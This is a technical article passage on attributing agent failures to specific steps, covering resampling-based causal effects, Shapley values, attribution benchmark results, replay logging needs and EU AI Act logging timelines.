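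Shah resamples each step many times and counts how often the run ends badly. But resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so a step that does nothing can appear to rescue the run when the agent happens to make a better decision later. Shah therefore attributes the bad outcome to the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. After this "point of commitment", resampling no longer helps.

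This rule picks a single step, so it can't divide the blame for a failure that needed two mistakes. Shah divides it by computing Shapley values over steps. The coalition value *v*(*C*) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in *C* keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest. Shah tested this on a simulated run of three steps that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 0.3. The coalition value is 0.09 with neither mistake kept, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. Each of the two steps therefore has a Shapley value of ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third. If the two mistakes are independent, resampling one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, although the total effect to be divided is only 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

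### Total and direct effects

Mahale separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. In each, the investigator resamples the action at step *k*, averages the outcome over the possible actions, and subtracts *y*, the outcome of the original run. The difference lies in what happens at the later steps:

- For the total effect with fresh randomness, the agent decides the later steps again with new random draws.
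- For the total effect with reused randomness, the agent decides them again with the original random draws.
- For the direct effect, the later actions stay exactly as they were.

A language model chooses each word by comparing a random number with the probabilities of the possible words. If an earlier step is changed and the run is repeated with the same random numbers, a later decision can change only because that step changed the model's input.

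Mahale's example is a chain of four steps, each with an action of 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 are fair coin flips that don't affect anything. Step 2, a retrieval, is also a fair coin flip. Step 4, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call values. In the original run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

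| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, reused randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Resampling step 1 with fresh randomness also redraws the retrieval. The retrieval is then 0 or 1 with equal odds, and so is the tool call. The average outcome drops by 0.50, to 1/2. Resampling only the retrieval gives the same result. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so taking more samples can't separate them.

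With reused randomness, resampling step 1 changes nothing, because the retrieval's random draw gives 1 again. Resampling the retrieval gives 0 half the time. The tool call then copies the 0, as it copied the retrieval's value in the original run, and the outcome falls to 0. The average outcome is 1/2, so the effect is −0.50. The investigator computes the direct effect by keeping the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1/2 or 1, averaging 3/4, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

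Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain. The rule selected the tool call in every run, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest effect when randomness was reused. Mahale doesn't treat this as an error in the rule, since the outcome became final at the tool call. An investigator therefore has to state whether a report identifies the step where the outcome became final or the step that most affected it.

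Step 1 and the retrieval tie because the effect compares an average over many new runs with a single old one. The tie disappears if we also average over runs in which step *k* keeps its action and only the later steps use fresh randomness. Keeping the retrieval at 1 then gives an average outcome of 0.95 and resampling it gives 0.50, a difference of −0.45. For both inert steps, the difference is 0. This version measures an action's average effect, which may differ from its effect in the run under investigation.

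*Thought Anchors* (2025) scores the sentences of a model's written reasoning. The model redraws a sentence and everything after it, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distributions. In two small reasoning models, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. A redrawn calculation would often give the same result, which may explain part of the difference.

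### When a decisive step scores zero

When randomness is reused, an inert step always scores exactly zero, but a step that affects the outcome can also score zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call in Mahale's chain does the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, so the outcome is 1/2. If resampling changes the retrieval to 0, the same random draw makes the tool call 1, and the outcome is still 1/2. The total effect is exactly zero because the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel. The direct effect alone is −0.25, because the outcome averages 1/4 when the tool call is held at 0.

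The total effect is exactly zero only when the two paths have equal weight, but unequal weights can be just as confusing. If the retrieval's own weight is 0.4 and the tool call's is 0.6, the total effect in such a run is +0.10 but the direct effect is −0.20.

Opposing paths also distort a natural summary of the results, the share of a step's effect that passed through later decisions. In one of Mahale's examples, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the effect through later decisions is +0.40, or 133% of the total. A real agent could have opposing paths if a document supported approving a loan but also caused a later check to raise a warning. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share, but now excludes such cases and reports how many there were.

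More basically, resampling can't measure the effect of an action the agent is certain to take. Redrawing it returns the same action every time, so every measured effect of that step is zero. A tool call that always copies the retrieval, for example, scores zero although it supplies half the outcome. An agent that always picks the most probable word would get zero at every step. Mahale recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. If it never did, the zero means that the experiment didn't test the step.

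The investigator can still force a different action, but by definition the agent wouldn't have taken it. The direct effect has a similar weakness, because holding the tool call at 1 after the retrieval has changed to 0 creates a combination that the agent would produce only one time in ten.

### Reusing randomness in practice

A run may not repeat exactly even when nothing in it is changed. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable word, and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because the number of requests a server processes together can slightly change the results of its arithmetic. Before changing any step, an investigator should therefore replay the run unchanged, and later ignore any effect smaller than the differences that appear in that replay.

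Once the resampled step changes the text, the later word probabilities change too, so the same random number can select a different word. If the change moves 18% of the probability from some words to others, the best possible way of matching the draws selects the same word in both runs 82% of the time. In Mahale's simulations, reusing the random number did so 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words and 0.4% of the time with 100,000. The better method requires the original word probabilities as well as the random numbers. The simulations used artificial probabilities, and Mahale hasn't yet tried the method on a language model or a working agent.

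### How often methods find the faulty step

Shah's paper cites about 14% as the best accuracy for finding the faulty step in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Later systems have scored far higher. The 14% figure was also only a rough guide because, as Mahale points out, it is an average over four test conditions.

*DeFA* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 184 annotated failures. Its target is the earliest "decisive error", which *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the first step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one, and running the agent on from there, would turn failure into success. If a failure needed two mistakes, correcting either one would prevent it, but only the earlier one counts as the decisive error. If either mistake alone was enough to cause the failure, and the agent would still make the later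 one after the earlier was corrected, no single correction helps and there is no decisive error.

| Method | Runs by automatically generated teams | Runs by hand-crafted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The FALAT results are for the best configuration in *FALAT* (2026), and the rest come from Jin and colleagues. On the longer runs by hand-crafted teams, even the best system misses two thirds of the faulty steps. FALAT's accuracy on those runs rises to 53.4% if an answer within five steps of the faulty one counts as correct, which may be enough to show a developer where to start reading.

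Larger models don't reliably do better when they only read the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that commercial models were only modestly ahead of much smaller ones on the hand-crafted part. ReCast instead feeds the run to a model with 27 billion parameters, extracts the model's internal values at each step, and trains a small network on them to recognise the faulty step. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, it found 91.4% of the faulty steps after training on other runs from that benchmark. For the original Who&When, it had to be trained on a separate collection of runs, so its lower scores there are probably a better guide to its performance on an unfamiliar agent.

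ReCast predicts which step has the label without rerunning the agent. A developer who needs to know whether that step caused the failure still has to change it and check whether the agent fails again.

### What a provider would have to record

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank three kinds of evidence about a step's contribution. The weakest is signs of progress during the run, the next is evidence that later decisions used the step's information, and the strongest is a replay of the run with the step changed. They note that the text of a run isn't enough for a replay when tools have hidden state or outside services have changed. The investigator then also needs snapshots of the environment and the random seeds.

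Mahale turns these needs into a list of twelve requirements. The main ones for replaying a step are:

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which output each one used | To know what to hold fixed before the changed step |
| The full input and output of every step | To compare the new action with the original |
| The exact rule that scores the outcome, without a model in it | To keep a model's own randomness out of the result |
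| A key that reproduces each random draw from the run and step numbers | To reuse the original randomness |
| The word probabilities at each draw | To match the draws as closely as possible |
| The model version, software and hardware | To separate the agent's behaviour from the server's |
| What each tool read from the outside world, and when | To avoid comparing two different situations |
| Whether each tool's effects can be undone | To avoid issuing a second refund during a test |

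The word probabilities take the most storage. The random keys add no overhead if a developer includes them from the start, but nobody can add them to a finished run. Without them, a total-effect calculation meant to reuse the original randomness will use fresh randomness without warning, and steps that had no effect on the outcome can again score as highly as decisive ones.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require most of this. According to Mahale, its rules on technical documentation (Article 11) and automatic logging (Article 12) for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right of affected people to an explanation (Article 86) and the duty to investigate the causes of serious incidents (Article 73) were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. For sixteen months, people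 can therefore demand explanations of decisions for which the Act doesn't yet require any logs.

The right to an explanation covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so it doesn't require anyone to identify the step that caused the result. Once the logging rules apply, they will set minimum log content for only one of these high-risk uses, remote biometric identification. A European standard on logging, whose draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026, may add more detail. Providers will have to keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for as little as six months, so someone who contests a loan decision a year later may find that the record of the run no longer exists.
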